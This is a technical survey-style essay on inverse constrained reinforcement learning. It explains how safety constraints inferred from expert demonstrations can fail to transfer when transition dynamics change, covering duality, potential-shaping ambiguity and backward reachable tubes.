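# When safety constraints learned from demonstrations still hold under new dynamics

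## Constraints, demonstrations and a change of dynamics

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the rules an expert was obeying from a record of the expert's behaviour. It builds on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The reward function usually describes the task, such as reaching a destination quickly, but omits most of what a competent person would refuse to do on the way. These limits are hard to write down because they can depend on the situation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the gap that drivers keep when they merge onto a highway, which can shrink in slow, dense traffic and has to grow in bad weather. ICRL estimates this constraint from the drivers'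 trajectories and a known reward.

Recovering a constraint instead of copying the expert's actions is attractive because an engineer can then impose the constraint on a different vehicle or road. But the expert was responding to one environment with its own physics, so whatever the engineer infers from the expert's behaviour also depends on those physics.

### The constrained decision problem

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states s and actions a, a transition law P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution μ over starting states, a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). A policy π assigns probabilities to the actions in each state. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later amounts count for less, so the expected discounted reward of a policy is

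R(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

and its expected discounted cost C(π) is the same sum with c in place of r. The agent's problem is to maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b. The budget b is the largest expected discounted cost that the problem permits (some papers write it ε or α).

If costs are never negative, a budget of zero gives a hard constraint, so the policy may never take an action that carries a cost, even with a small probability. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, consider only this case and argue that the restriction is mild because safety rules and physical limits are often hard. A positive budget gives a soft constraint, which limits only the average cost. The policy may enter a very high-cost state if it does so rarely enough. How often it does so depends on P, so the same policy with the same cost function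 can stay within budget in one environment and exceed it in another.

Occupancy measures show exactly where the transition law enters. The occupancy measure of a policy is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair. Expected reward and expected cost are both linear in ρ: up to the factor 1 − γ, each is a sum of ρ(s, a) times r(s, a) or c(s, a). The measure itself has to balance, in the sense that the time spent in a state must equal the time that flows into it:

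Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′), for every state s,

where the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains that, with finitely many states and actions, the non-negative solutions of these equations are precisely the occupancy measures that some policy can produce. The whole problem is therefore a linear programme, and P appears only in the balance equations. If P′ replaces P, the reward, the cost and the budget all stay as they were, but the set of achievable behaviours moves. An inequality that screened out the dangerous behaviours in the old set now has to screen them out of a new one.

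### When a penalty can replace the constraint

Most algorithms do not handle the constraint directly. They form the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0,

and for a fixed multiplier λ the term λb is a constant, so what remains is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with reward r − λc. The multiplier acts as a price per unit of cost. The algorithm raises it while the policy overspends the budget and lowers it while the policy underspends.

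*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that a constrained problem and its penalised form have the same optimal value if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare. A hard constraint fails that condition, because no policy can have a cost below zero. But in a finite environment the problem is a linear programme, and a linear programme that has an optimum has no duality gap. So for a given P, if any policy satisfies the hard constraint, some finite multiplier on the cost gives the two forms the same optimal value. Any larger multiplier also gives them exactly the same optimal policies, because a policy with positive cost can at best tie at the first multiplier and does worse at a higher one.

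A soft constraint can't always be replaced by a term added to the reward. The same blog post gives an example with two states, left and right. On the left the agent may stay or move right; on the right it can only stay. γ is zero, so only the first step counts, and the agent starts on the left three-quarters of the time. Moving right or being on the right earns a reward of 1. A second reward, which must average at least zero, is −1 for moving and +1 for already being on the right. The best policy moves with probability one third, which makes the second reward average exactly zero. Adding λ times the second reward to the first makes moving worth 1 − λ and staying on the left worth 0. If λ is below 1, the agent always moves and violates the constraint. If λ is above 1, it never moves and forgoes reward. At λ = 1 all policies tie, so no value of λ makes moving with probability one third the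 unique best policy.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state that the constrained optima always lie among the policies that maximise the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but that other policies, including ones that violate the constraint, may also maximise it. The two problems select the same policy only when the maximiser is unique. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much as possible in another, and every policy maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. They also note that the right multipliers depend on the transition probabilities, so multipliers that are right for P may be wrong for P′. When the transition law is uncertain, even the optimal values of the constrained problem and its dual can differ. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for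 Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case in which a range of possible transition probabilities produces a duality gap, which closes when the range shrinks to a single value.

### Inferring the constraint from behaviour

ICRL infers the cost function from demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cartoon in which an agent can reach its goal by an upper or a lower bridge. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world there is a lion on it, which is missing from the simulator where the agent trains. The expert takes the upper bridge. Judged by reward alone, this is a mistake, but the amount of reward the expert gives up is evidence of a constraint, because someone who gives up reward to avoid a place presumably has a reason.

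An algorithm does this in a loop. It begins with no constraint and finds the policy that earns the most reward, which in the cartoon crosses the lower bridge. It compares that policy's trajectories with the expert's and raises the cost wherever the learner goes and the expert does not. It then solves the constrained problem under the new cost, where it may find another forbidden shortcut, and repeats these steps until the learner's behaviour matches the expert's.

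In the version by Anwar and colleagues, the estimate is a neural network ζ(s, a) with values between 0 and 1, where 1 means "permitted", and the cost is 1 − ζ. Each update follows the gradient of log ζ averaged over the expert's trajectories, minus the same average over the learner's. The two terms cancel for state-action pairs that the expert and the learner visit equally often. Because the network never outputs exactly 1, no policy could meet a budget of zero, so Anwar and colleagues use a very small positive budget. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) similarly describes the outer step of a related method as training a classifier to separate the states the learner visits from those the expert visits.

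The full procedure nests three optimisations, over the cost, the multiplier and the policy. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats their interdependence as a complication inherent in the approach. The procedure also assumes that the reward is known in advance, because otherwise an expert who avoids the lower bridge might be obeying a rule or might just prefer the upper one. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) says this assumption is often unrealistic and develops a method that doesn't need it.

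Scobee and Sastry (2019) introduced the probabilistic form of this approach in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They credit earlier work by Glen Chou and colleagues with the basic inference that if the demonstrator passed over a trajectory with a higher reward, that trajectory must contain something forbidden. The earlier work had no way to rank the many constraints that would fit the demonstrations.

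Scobee and Sastry rank constraints by assuming that the expert is noisily optimal. Under a given constraint, each permitted trajectory τ has probability proportional to exp(r(τ)), where r(τ) is its total reward, and forbidden trajectories have probability zero. Forbidding some trajectories makes the remaining ones more probable, so the most likely constraint is the one that removes the most probability from the unconstrained model while permitting every demonstration.

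Taken literally, this rule is best satisfied by forbidding every state-action pair that the demonstrations do not contain, which is absurd. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by building the constraint from minimal pieces, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature of the environment. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the piece that eliminates the most remaining probability. It stops when the next piece would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated trajectories, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). After i steps, this greedy algorithm has eliminated at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best combination of i pieces would eliminate. This fraction is never below about 63 per cent.

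The result is a preference for the smallest constraint set that explains the data. Later methods kept this preference; Anwar and colleagues, for instance, add a term that pushes ζ towards "permitted". The preference is a sensible guard against overfitting, but the demonstrations do not support it, and Scobee and Sastry's experiments show what it leaves out.

In a nine-by-nine grid world, with 100 simulated demonstrations of a trip from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, the algorithm found constraints that agreed with the true ones but missed a forbidden action, the diagonal move up and to the left. Nobody making that trip would use this move, so its absence from the demonstrations was not evidence that it was forbidden. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but left some of its cells unmarked and marked three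 cells wrongly. The unmarked cells did no harm in this test because the marked ones already made people unlikely to enter them, but they might matter with a different start, goal or way of moving. Such an algorithm returns only one member of the feasible cost set, the far larger set of all cost functions that would make the expert's policy optimal.

The method also depends on the source environment's transition law, P. Scobee and Sastry compare the demonstrations with predictions from a model that includes P. Their procedure forbids any action that is certain to lead to a state with no permitted actions, and repeats this step until there are no more actions to forbid. Some of these prohibitions therefore follow from P rather than from a rule the expert held. The likelihood formula is exact only for deterministic transitions, and the method requires that no demonstration violate the constraint.

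### What may change, and what to ask of the constraint

The target environment, where somebody applies the inferred constraint, may differ in several ways from the source environment, where the expert acted. The transitions may be noisier, as on ice, where the same steering command leads to a wider spread of positions. The agent may have less control authority, meaning less power to alter its own motion, as when a loaded lorry needs a longer distance to stop. Its body may be different, in which case its actions may no longer correspond to the expert's, and only a constraint on shared quantities such as position still makes sense. The reward may also differ, which leaves the transition law unchanged but sends the optimal policy to places where the old reward gave the expert no reason to go. Anwar and colleagues report that their learned constraints transfer to agents with other bodies and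 other rewards.

*ILCL* (2025), which learns constraints about the order and timing of events, uses a typical test. It moves the learned constraints to newly generated environments, trains a new constrained policy in each, and counts how many of that policy's trajectories violate the true constraint. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports this kind of violation rate along with the reward that the agent collects before its first violation. These measurements are reasonable, but they don't separate questions that can have different answers.

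One question is whether the constraint forbids the right things, meaning that the inferred cost ĉ matches the true cost c*. In the lion example, if the true cost falls on every square of the lower bridge but the algorithm has marked only the squares at its two ends, the costs don't match, because the algorithm leaves most of the bridge unmarked. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that a different mismatch is normal, because the learner recovers the states from which a violation has become unavoidable.

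A separate question is whether every policy that obeys the constraint is safe. In the source environment, marking the two ends of the bridge may be enough. An agent that moves one square at a time cannot reach the middle without crossing an end, so obeying the wrong constraint still keeps it away from the lion. If the agent can jump two squares, or a wind blows it sideways, it can reach the middle without violating the constraint. A low violation rate describes only the policy that the experimenters happened to train, and another policy that obeys ĉ equally well may behave worse.

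Obeying a constraint can also reduce the reward an agent earns. A constraint that forbids the whole riverbank protects the agent from the lion under almost any dynamics, but it also prevents the agent from reaching the upper bridge. Less extreme versions of this problem are easy to create by accident, because a safety margin that was sensible for a clumsy expert may rule out routes that are safe for a more agile agent. Yue and colleagues study when an inferred constraint still permits a nearly optimal policy after the dynamics change.

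## Which cost functions the demonstrations cannot tell apart

When an expert walks past the lower bridge and takes the upper one, the danger might be on a single plank of the lower bridge or on every plank. There might also be no danger on the bridge, only a rule against turning left at the fork. These explanations fit the demonstrations equally well, but they imply different behavior once somebody moves the bridge. So it helps to know exactly which cost functions fit the demonstrations.

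Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, characterise which cost functions demonstrations cannot distinguish in environments with finitely many states and actions. They assume that the transition law, the reward and the expert's policy are known exactly, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not reduce the remaining ambiguity.

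### Three kinds of state-action pair

The characterisation rests on the expert's reward advantage. Write V^r(s) for the expected discounted reward of an expert who starts in state s, and Q^r(s, a) for the same quantity when the expert first takes action a and only then returns to its usual policy. The advantage is the difference,

A(s, a) = Q^r(s, a) − V^r(s),

which is the reward that a single departure from the expert's policy would gain or lose. V^c(s) and Q^c(s, a) are the corresponding quantities for cost.

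The feasible cost set, which holds every cost that makes the expert's policy optimal, even includes one that forbids everything the expert did not do. Yue and colleagues therefore keep only the members in which as few state-action pairs as possible cost more than the expert's own behaviour. They prove that a cost function belongs to this minimal set exactly when it meets three conditions:

- If the expert sometimes takes a in s, then Q^c(s, a) = V^c(s).
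- If the expert never takes a in s and A(s, a) > 0, then Q^c(s, a) > V^c(s).
- If the expert never takes a in s and A(s, a) ≤ 0, then Q^c(s, a) ≤ V^c(s).

The second condition matters most. It covers critical pairs, where a single departure from the expert's behavior would earn more reward than the expert earns. By the inference in the previous section, an expert who passes up that reward must be avoiding a cost.

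Unlike the second condition, which the demonstrations establish, the third is a convention about what to assume when there is no evidence. Where a departure earns no more than the expert's choice, the expert had no reason to make it, so under a hard constraint any cost is compatible with what the expert did. The proof includes this point and then sets the cost to zero by appeal to minimality. In the paper's informal introduction, a route also counts as forbidden if it earns exactly as much as the expert's and the expert did not take it. The formal result rightly drops this, because an expert who is indifferent between two routes may just pick one.

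For hard constraints the three conditions are enough. A standard identity relates the rewards of any two policies:

R(π) − R(π^E) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ ρ(s, a) A(s, a),

where π^E is the expert's policy and ρ is the occupancy measure of π. The sum can be positive only if π sometimes uses a critical pair. A cost on every critical pair, with a budget of zero, therefore rules out every policy that would earn more than the expert.

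The result for soft constraints is weaker than it looks. Yue and colleagues assume that the expert is deterministic, because an expert that mixes two actions reveals only the average cost of the mixture. They also prove that if a critical pair exists, the expert must use the whole budget, because otherwise it could get more reward by taking the better action with a small probability. But a finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies, so a deterministic expert can use exactly the whole budget only if b happens to equal the cost of one of them. The best policy under a soft constraint usually randomises, like the policy in the previous section's example that moved right with probability one third.

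There is a further problem, which is that the conditions check one departure at a time. Take a constructed case in which the agent starts in X or Y with equal probability, acts once and stops. The expert earns 1 at a cost of 1 in both places, and the budget is 1. In X the agent could instead earn 0.9 at no cost, and in Y it could earn 5 at a cost of 2. All three conditions hold. The alternative in Y earns more and costs more, and the alternative in X earns less and costs less. Yet a policy that takes both alternatives spends exactly 1 on average and earns 2.95, so the expert is not optimal after all. To exclude such combinations, a single price λ has to make every departure unattractive at once:

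A(s, a) ≤ λ (Q^c(s, a) − V^c(s)) for all pairs.

Hard constraints avoid this difficulty because an expert whose cost is already zero cannot reduce it further. The discussion below relies on hard constraints.

### The explicit form, and where the transition law enters

The three conditions lead to an explicit formula. They require the excess cost Q^c(s, a) − V^c(s) to be positive wherever the advantage is positive and to be zero or negative elsewhere. So one can write the excess cost as A(s, a) times a weight ζ(s, a) ≥ 0. The cost of a single step is the cost from that step onwards minus the discounted cost from the next state onwards. Putting these together gives

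c = Aζ + (E − γP)V,

where V stands for V^c and E copies the value of a state to each of its actions. For a single pair, this reads

c(s, a) = A(s, a) ζ(s, a) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

with the sum running over next states s′.

The first term penalizes critical pairs, and the weight ζ sets the size of the penalty. ζ must be strictly positive at every critical pair, or the second condition fails. Under a hard constraint, ζ must also be zero wherever the advantage is negative, since the cost would otherwise be negative.

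The second term is potential shaping. It adds V(s) in the present state and subtracts the discounted average of V over the next states. Along a trajectory, the total contribution is

V(s₀) − γV(s₁) + γV(s₁) − γ²V(s₂) + γ²V(s₂) − …

Everything cancels except V(s₀). Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected cost by the same amount, the average of V over the starting states, so the ranking of policies by cost stays the same. Shaping can still change whether a policy meets a budget, unless that average is zero or the budget changes by the same amount.

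Now suppose the dynamics change from P to P′ and the engineer keeps the old cost function. The cancellation fails, because the cost function subtracts the average of V under P while the agent moves according to P′. A little algebra shows what remains:

(E − γP)V = (E − γP′)V + γ(P′ − P)V.

The first part on the right is shaping under the new dynamics and is harmless in the same way as before. The second part adds a real penalty or bonus to particular actions. Nobody intended it, and the demonstrations could not have revealed it because it was exactly zero in the source environment.

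The first term also depends on P, though less visibly, because the advantage A is a forecast of long-run reward and so depends on where actions lead. Suppose a headwind on the lower bridge made the crossing as slow as the detour. The lion would make the bridge just as dangerous as before, but the shortcut would no longer save any time. Its advantage would no longer be positive, so the pair would no longer be critical, and an expert's demonstrations in that environment would contain no evidence of the lion.

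Yue and colleagues put a number on this dependence. Take two problems with the same reward, one with transition law P and expert advantage A, the other with P̂ and Â. For every cost c in the set for the first problem there is some ĉ in the set for the second with

|c − ĉ| ≤ γ |(P − P̂)V| + |A − Â| ζ

at every state-action pair. They use the bound to show how errors in an estimated transition law carry over to the estimated cost, but it holds equally well if P̂ is the true law of a target environment. Their limit on ζ contains the smallest non-zero advantage in the denominator. If the expert gave up only a sliver of reward to avoid something, the bound is correspondingly loose.

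The bound guarantees that some cost in the target's set lies near c, but c itself may lie outside the set, so transfer is not guaranteed. Under a hard constraint, even a small difference can change which actions are allowed, because a cost of 0.01 forbids an action that a cost of 0 would permit.

### Two costs that agree until the destinations swap

A constructed example shows how much damage shaping can do. An agent starts in s₀ and has two actions. "Right" gives a reward of 2 and leads to F, and "left" gives a reward of 1 and leads to G. From F or G the agent takes one final step, which gives no reward, and the episode ends. The budget is zero, and the expert goes left.

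Going right would have earned 1 more, so (s₀, right) is a critical pair and going right must have a positive cost. At least two cost functions satisfy this. One assigns a cost of 1 to being at F. Another assigns a cost of γ to going right from s₀ and no cost to being at F. Under both, the total discounted cost is γ for going right and 0 for going left, so no behaviour in this environment could distinguish them.

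In the formula, both candidates have A = 1 and ζ = γ at (s₀, right). They differ only in V, so the difference between them is potential shaping. The candidate that assigns the cost to the action has V = 0 everywhere, and the one that assigns it to the state F has V(F) = 1 and V = 0 elsewhere.

The destinations are now swapped, so that right leads to G and left leads to F, but the rewards stay attached to the actions. The table also includes a third candidate cost function, which assigns a cost to both the action and the place.

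| Inferred cost | Source: right | Source: left | Target: right | Target: left | What the agent does in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at F | γ | 0 | 0 | γ | goes right, earns 2, avoids F |
| γ on (s₀, right) | γ | 0 | γ | 0 | goes left, earns 1, enters F |
| both | 2γ | 0 | γ | γ | has no permitted action |

The demonstrations don't show whether the expert was avoiding F or obeying a rule against going right. If the expert was avoiding F, the first candidate gives the best possible outcome, while the second sends the agent into F for less reward. If the expert was obeying the rule, the second candidate is better because the first breaks it.

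This example illustrates the general definition in Yue and colleagues' 2025 paper, which treats two costs as equivalent if their difference, multiplied by the Lagrange multiplier, is potential shaping under P. Equivalence under P does not guarantee equivalence under another transition law. After the swap, a function V that turned one candidate into the other would need V(s₀) = −γ to account for "right" and V(s₀) = γ to account for "left", which is impossible for any positive γ.

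A preference for small constraints does not distinguish the first two candidates, because each penalizes exactly one thing. The 2024 paper by Yue and colleagues settles the choice by convention. For hard constraints, they set V to zero and exclude any state in which every action violates the constraint, on the grounds that no expert policy exists there to explain. If the true cost is at F, the formula therefore excludes F and puts the whole cost on (s₀, right), which is the candidate under which the agent enters F after the swap.

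The inference loop from the previous section would tend towards the third candidate. On the first pass, its policy goes right and visits F. The expert does neither, so the loop assigns a cost to both. This leaves the agent with no permitted action in the target, even though penalizing both seems cautious.

Swapping the robot's actions is an extreme change, but smaller changes in where an action leads have the same effect to a lesser degree, because the leftover cost γ(P′ − P)V grows in proportion to the change. The example is also the simplest case of a learner marking what leads to danger instead of the danger itself, as it does when it learns a backward reachable tube.

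### Size, unvisited states and idle prohibitions

Shaping is the most interesting ambiguity, but there are others, and some of them are easier to run into.

The first ambiguity is the scale of the cost function. Scale doesn't matter under a hard constraint, which forbids every state-action pair with a positive cost, however small, in the source environment and in any other. It matters a good deal under a soft constraint, because the agent weighs the cost against a budget.

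Yue and colleagues give an example in which an agent has to travel up a grid two columns wide, and the direct route passes through a cell whose true cost is 1. The budget is 0.8, leaving out discounting, which multiplies every figure here by the same factor. The expert therefore goes round the cell. An inferred cost of 0.85 would also account for this detour, since it too is over budget. In the target environment, the step into the cell succeeds only nine times in ten and otherwise carries the agent into the neighbouring column. The direct route's expected cost is now 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 under the inferred cost function, so the agent takes it, but its true expected cost is 0.9, which is over budget.

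The example works only if the agent may not randomise. An expert who never enters the cell uses none of the budget, and by the 2024 paper's result such an expert is not optimal if a better action is available. An expert who randomised could take the direct route four times in five, stay within budget and get more reward. Even with randomising ruled out, the worry about size remains, because the three conditions require a critical pair to have a higher cost than the expert's behaviour but don't specify how much higher.

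The proof that critical pairs must carry a cost applies only to states the expert visits with positive probability. What the expert would do in any other state has no effect on its total reward or cost, so the argument fails there. In the algorithms of Yue and colleagues, the learner can explore and observe what the expert would do in each state the learner visits, but recorded demonstrations show only what the expert did in the states it reached. This limitation matters more after the dynamics change, because the learner may then reach states the expert never did. Recordings of a driver who has never skidded, for example, don't show what to avoid while skidding on an icy road.

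Finally, some prohibitions never reduce the expert's reward, like the one on the diagonal move that Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed. Yue and colleagues found the same thing when they ran six exploration strategies in four grid worlds, where the environment replaced the chosen action with a random one 5 per cent of the time. They measured how far the inferred constraints overlapped with the true ones, and in two of the four worlds the overlap levelled off below a perfect match. The learner had found the constrained cells that blocked a higher reward but missed those that made no difference to the best route.

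The policies learned in these worlds still approached the expert's reward and cost. By that measure, the constraint succeeded in the source environment, and more training would not have exposed the cells it missed. The error would appear only when a new goal or new dynamics made those cells worth entering and the agent entered them.

### The mirror image, with known constraints and an unknown reward

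So far the reward has been known and the constraint unknown. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the costs and their budgets and tries to recover the reward. The geometry is much the same, and for this problem there is a theorem about new transition laws.

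Their setting adds a regulariser to the objective, a term that penalises some policies more than others regardless of reward. The usual choice is entropy regularisation, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices spread out. It makes the optimal policy unique and gives every action some probability, so the agent's behaviour is far more informative. When an ordinary optimal agent always goes left, we can infer only that left is at least as good as right, but if an entropy-regularised agent goes left 70 per cent of the time, we can also infer how much better left is.

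Earlier work by Cao and colleagues and by Skalse and colleagues showed that, without constraints, an entropy-regularised expert's reward can be identified up to potential shaping. This result fails when a constraint is active, meaning that the expert satisfies it with no room to spare. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show why using an example with one state and two actions.

The second action has a reward of 2 and the first has a reward of 0. The regularised agent would take the second action about 88 per cent of the time without the constraint, which limits it to 75 per cent. An observer who sees only the 75 per cent can't determine the difference in reward. An unconstrained agent would behave this way if the second action's reward were log 3, or about 1.10, higher than the first's. An agent under the constraint would behave this way for any difference of at least log 3, including the true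 difference of 2 or a difference of 200, because it can't take the second action more often however much it prefers it.

With only one state, potential shaping amounts to adding the same constant to both actions, which leaves the difference between them alone. So the range from 1.10 upwards is a new ambiguity on top of shaping. In general, the rewards that explain the expert are

∇f(ρ^E) + U + C,

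where f is the regulariser, ρ^E is the expert's occupancy measure, U is the set of all shaping terms (E − γP)V, and C contains every non-negative combination of the cost functions of the active constraints. If the regulariser lets the expert avoid some actions altogether, there is a further freedom, because lowering the reward of an action nobody takes changes nothing.

For a recovered reward to work elsewhere, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour require that all rewards that explain the expert produce the same optimal behaviour, for all transition laws in some neighbourhood of the original, however small, and for all constraint budgets. They prove, under conditions that entropy regularisation satisfies, that this happens if and only if the learner has identified the true reward up to a constant, so identifying it up to shaping is not enough.

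This is because, as the left/right example illustrates, a shaping term is invisible only under the transition law used to construct it. The proof uses two transition laws, arbitrarily close to the original, such that only constant shaping terms are invisible under both. Constants remain invisible because the next-state probabilities always add up to one, so if V equals k in every state, then (E − γP)V equals (1 − γ)k for any P.

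This is bad news for a learner with no prior restrictions on the reward. With n states there are n independent shaping terms, so with more than one state the condition always fails. The remedy is to restrict the rewards that the learner considers. Suppose they are all weighted sums of some features, the columns of a matrix Φ, and let Ψ be the matrix of constraint costs. If

rank[Φ, E − γP, Ψ] = rank Φ + rank[E − γP, Ψ],

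then no reward in the class, apart from zero, can be imitated by a mixture of shaping and constraint costs, and the demonstrations identify the reward exactly. One can check the condition before collecting any data, though only by someone who already knows the source's transition law and constraints. Another route is to collect demonstrations from several experts with different dynamics.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour test the rank condition in a grid world with 36 cells, giving the learner the expert's exact occupancy measure to rule out sampling error. They compare a class of rewards with a feature for each of the 20 boundary cells, which meets the condition, and a class with a feature for every cell, which does not. The learner learns under tight constraints and then has to act with the constraints effectively removed. Its loss of reward is zero to within rounding with the smaller class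 and only 0.0017 with the larger. Learners that ignored the constraints during inference lose 0.29 and 0.59.

These results support the theory, but only in part. The test changes the budgets and keeps the transition law fixed, so it leaves untested the half of the theorem about changes in the transition law, which matters most here. The loss with the larger class was also modest, because the theorem concerns exact agreement across a whole neighbourhood of transition laws, and a learner can fail that standard and still do tolerably well in one target.

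The argument about shaping carries over to an unknown cost because it uses only the transition law, but the theorem does not, since it concerns rewards and relies on regularisation. Adding a constant k to a reward is harmless in every environment. Adding k to a cost, however, raises the expected cost of every policy by k/(1 − γ), and a policy that was within a fixed budget may then exceed it. A constraint learner therefore still has to determine this constant.

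## Whether the learner recovers the failure set or the states that lead to it

The example with the swapped destinations depended on whether the cost belonged to a place or to the action that led there. Physical systems have a similar ambiguity, because momentum can make a crash unavoidable some time before it happens. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on motion planning, describes a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. The vehicle hasn't hit anything yet, but it will, because stopping in time would require braking at about 190 m/s², almost twenty times the acceleration of gravity.

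A careful driver never hits the wall and never enters a state from which the car can no longer avoid it. A learner that sees only careful driving could therefore learn a constraint that covers only the wall, or one that also covers all of those states. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, by Mohamad Qadri and colleagues, argues that the usual inference loop returns the larger set. This matters for transfer because weaker brakes enlarge that set without moving the wall.

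### The failure set and its tube

Let F be the failure set, the states in which the true constraint is already violated. Its backward reachable tube (BRT) under a transition law P is

BRT(F) = { s : every policy that starts in s has a positive probability of entering F }.

The words "positive probability" matter only when transitions are random. A hard constraint allows no chance of failure, so a state from which the best policy still fails one time in a hundred belongs in the tube. Control engineers often specify the limits of a disturbance such as wind without assigning it probabilities. The tube then contains the states from which the disturbance can force the system into F whatever the controller does. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) uses this definition.

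The idea of states that inevitably lead to failure is older than constraint learning. Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable collision states*, define an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually follows whatever the robot does. They stress that the definition accounts for the dynamics of both the robot and the obstacles, which may be moving. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* notes that such states are hard to characterise, and that most approximations are either too conservative or fail to guarantee safety.

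From any state outside the tube, the agent can still avoid failure indefinitely. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, call a set of states safe if it contains no failures and if, from each of its states, some choice of controls keeps the system inside the set. The complement of F satisfies only the first requirement, since it includes a car two metres from the wall at 100 km/h, which can no longer avoid a crash. The complement of the tube satisfies both. It is also the largest set that does, which *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) states as a central property of the tube.

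F describes what the expert wants to avoid, and P determines how much larger than F the tube is. If the controller loses some of its available actions, or the wind gets stronger, the tube may grow but cannot shrink.

### Why avoiding one means avoiding the other

Qadri and colleagues prove that, under a fixed transition law, the constrained problem has the same solutions whether the hard constraint forbids only the states in F or every state in BRT(F).

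A policy that never enters the tube never enters F, because F is part of the tube. For the converse, suppose a policy enters the tube with probability p > 0. Once inside, every policy has some positive probability of entering F. If that probability is q for this policy, it enters F with probability at least pq > 0. A policy that never enters F therefore never enters the tube.

The two constraints permit exactly the same policies. Reward plays no part in the argument, so the same policies are also optimal for any task the expert might have. (If the agent starts inside the tube, neither constraint permits any policy.)

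The proof uses only two properties of the tube, namely that it contains F and that no policy can be sure of staying out of F from inside it. It works equally well for any set M with

F ⊆ M ⊆ BRT(F).

An engineer could mark as forbidden the wall, the whole tube of states from which hitting the wall is unavoidable, or the wall and an arbitrary half of the tube. All three constraints would permit the same policies in the source environment.

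This ambiguity is harder to resolve than most of those in the previous section. If a learner has missed a forbidden cell because the cell made no difference to the best route, an expert with another destination may reveal it. But experts who obey the constraint stay out of the tube in every task, so demonstrations of more tasks under P would still fit every M equally well. The M that the learner returns depends on how the learner works.

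### What the classifier marks

Qadri and colleagues answer this question for an idealised version of the loop. Their expert is entropy-regularised and never enters F, so it takes every course of action the constraint permits with positive probability. The learner maximises the same objective but starts with no constraint, so its policy reaches every state, including those in F.

A classifier then compares the states that the learner visits with those that the expert visits. Write ρ⁰(s) for how often the learner is in state s and ρᴱ(s) for how often the expert is. The best possible classifier assigns each state the score

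ĉ(s) = log( ρ⁰(s) / ρᴱ(s) ).

A state that the learner visits twice as often as the expert scores 0.69, and one that it visits a hundred times as often scores 4.6. The score is infinite only if the expert never visits the state. By the argument above, the expert never enters the tube, and the proof assumes that the expert visits every state outside it. After a single round of the loop, the states with an infinite score are therefore exactly BRT(F).

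More rounds would not shrink this set to F. If the learner maximises its objective while avoiding the marked states, it has the same objective and the same available policies as the expert, so it arrives at the same policy. The learner and expert then visit every state equally often, and the classifier cannot tell them apart.

The theorem assumes that the expert covers every state outside the tube, that the classifier is perfect, and that the constraint is hard and depends only on the state. Coverage is the most demanding assumption, and entropy alone doesn't guarantee it. Suppose a wall runs across the whole map, and the far side is safe but the expert could reach it only by driving through the wall. If the simulator only records the crash, a learner with no constraint drives through the wall and visits the far side. The classifier then gives the whole far side an infinite score. It therefore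 returns the tube plus any safe states that the learner reaches and the expert can't. Including these states doesn't reduce performance in the source environment, where no permitted policy reaches them, but it might reduce performance considerably in a target environment where the agent can go around the wall.

Real demonstrations are also finite. If the expert passes through some safe state on one trip in a thousand, 150 independent demonstrations will miss it about 86 per cent of the time, and a perfect classifier would then forbid it. Yuxuan Yang and Hussein Sibai observed this problem in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. One of their systems is a robot whose controls set its velocity directly, so it can stop at once and its tube is just the obstacle. The constraint learned from 150 demonstrations correctly identified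 the obstacle, but it also forbade areas far from the obstacle that the expert had rarely visited.

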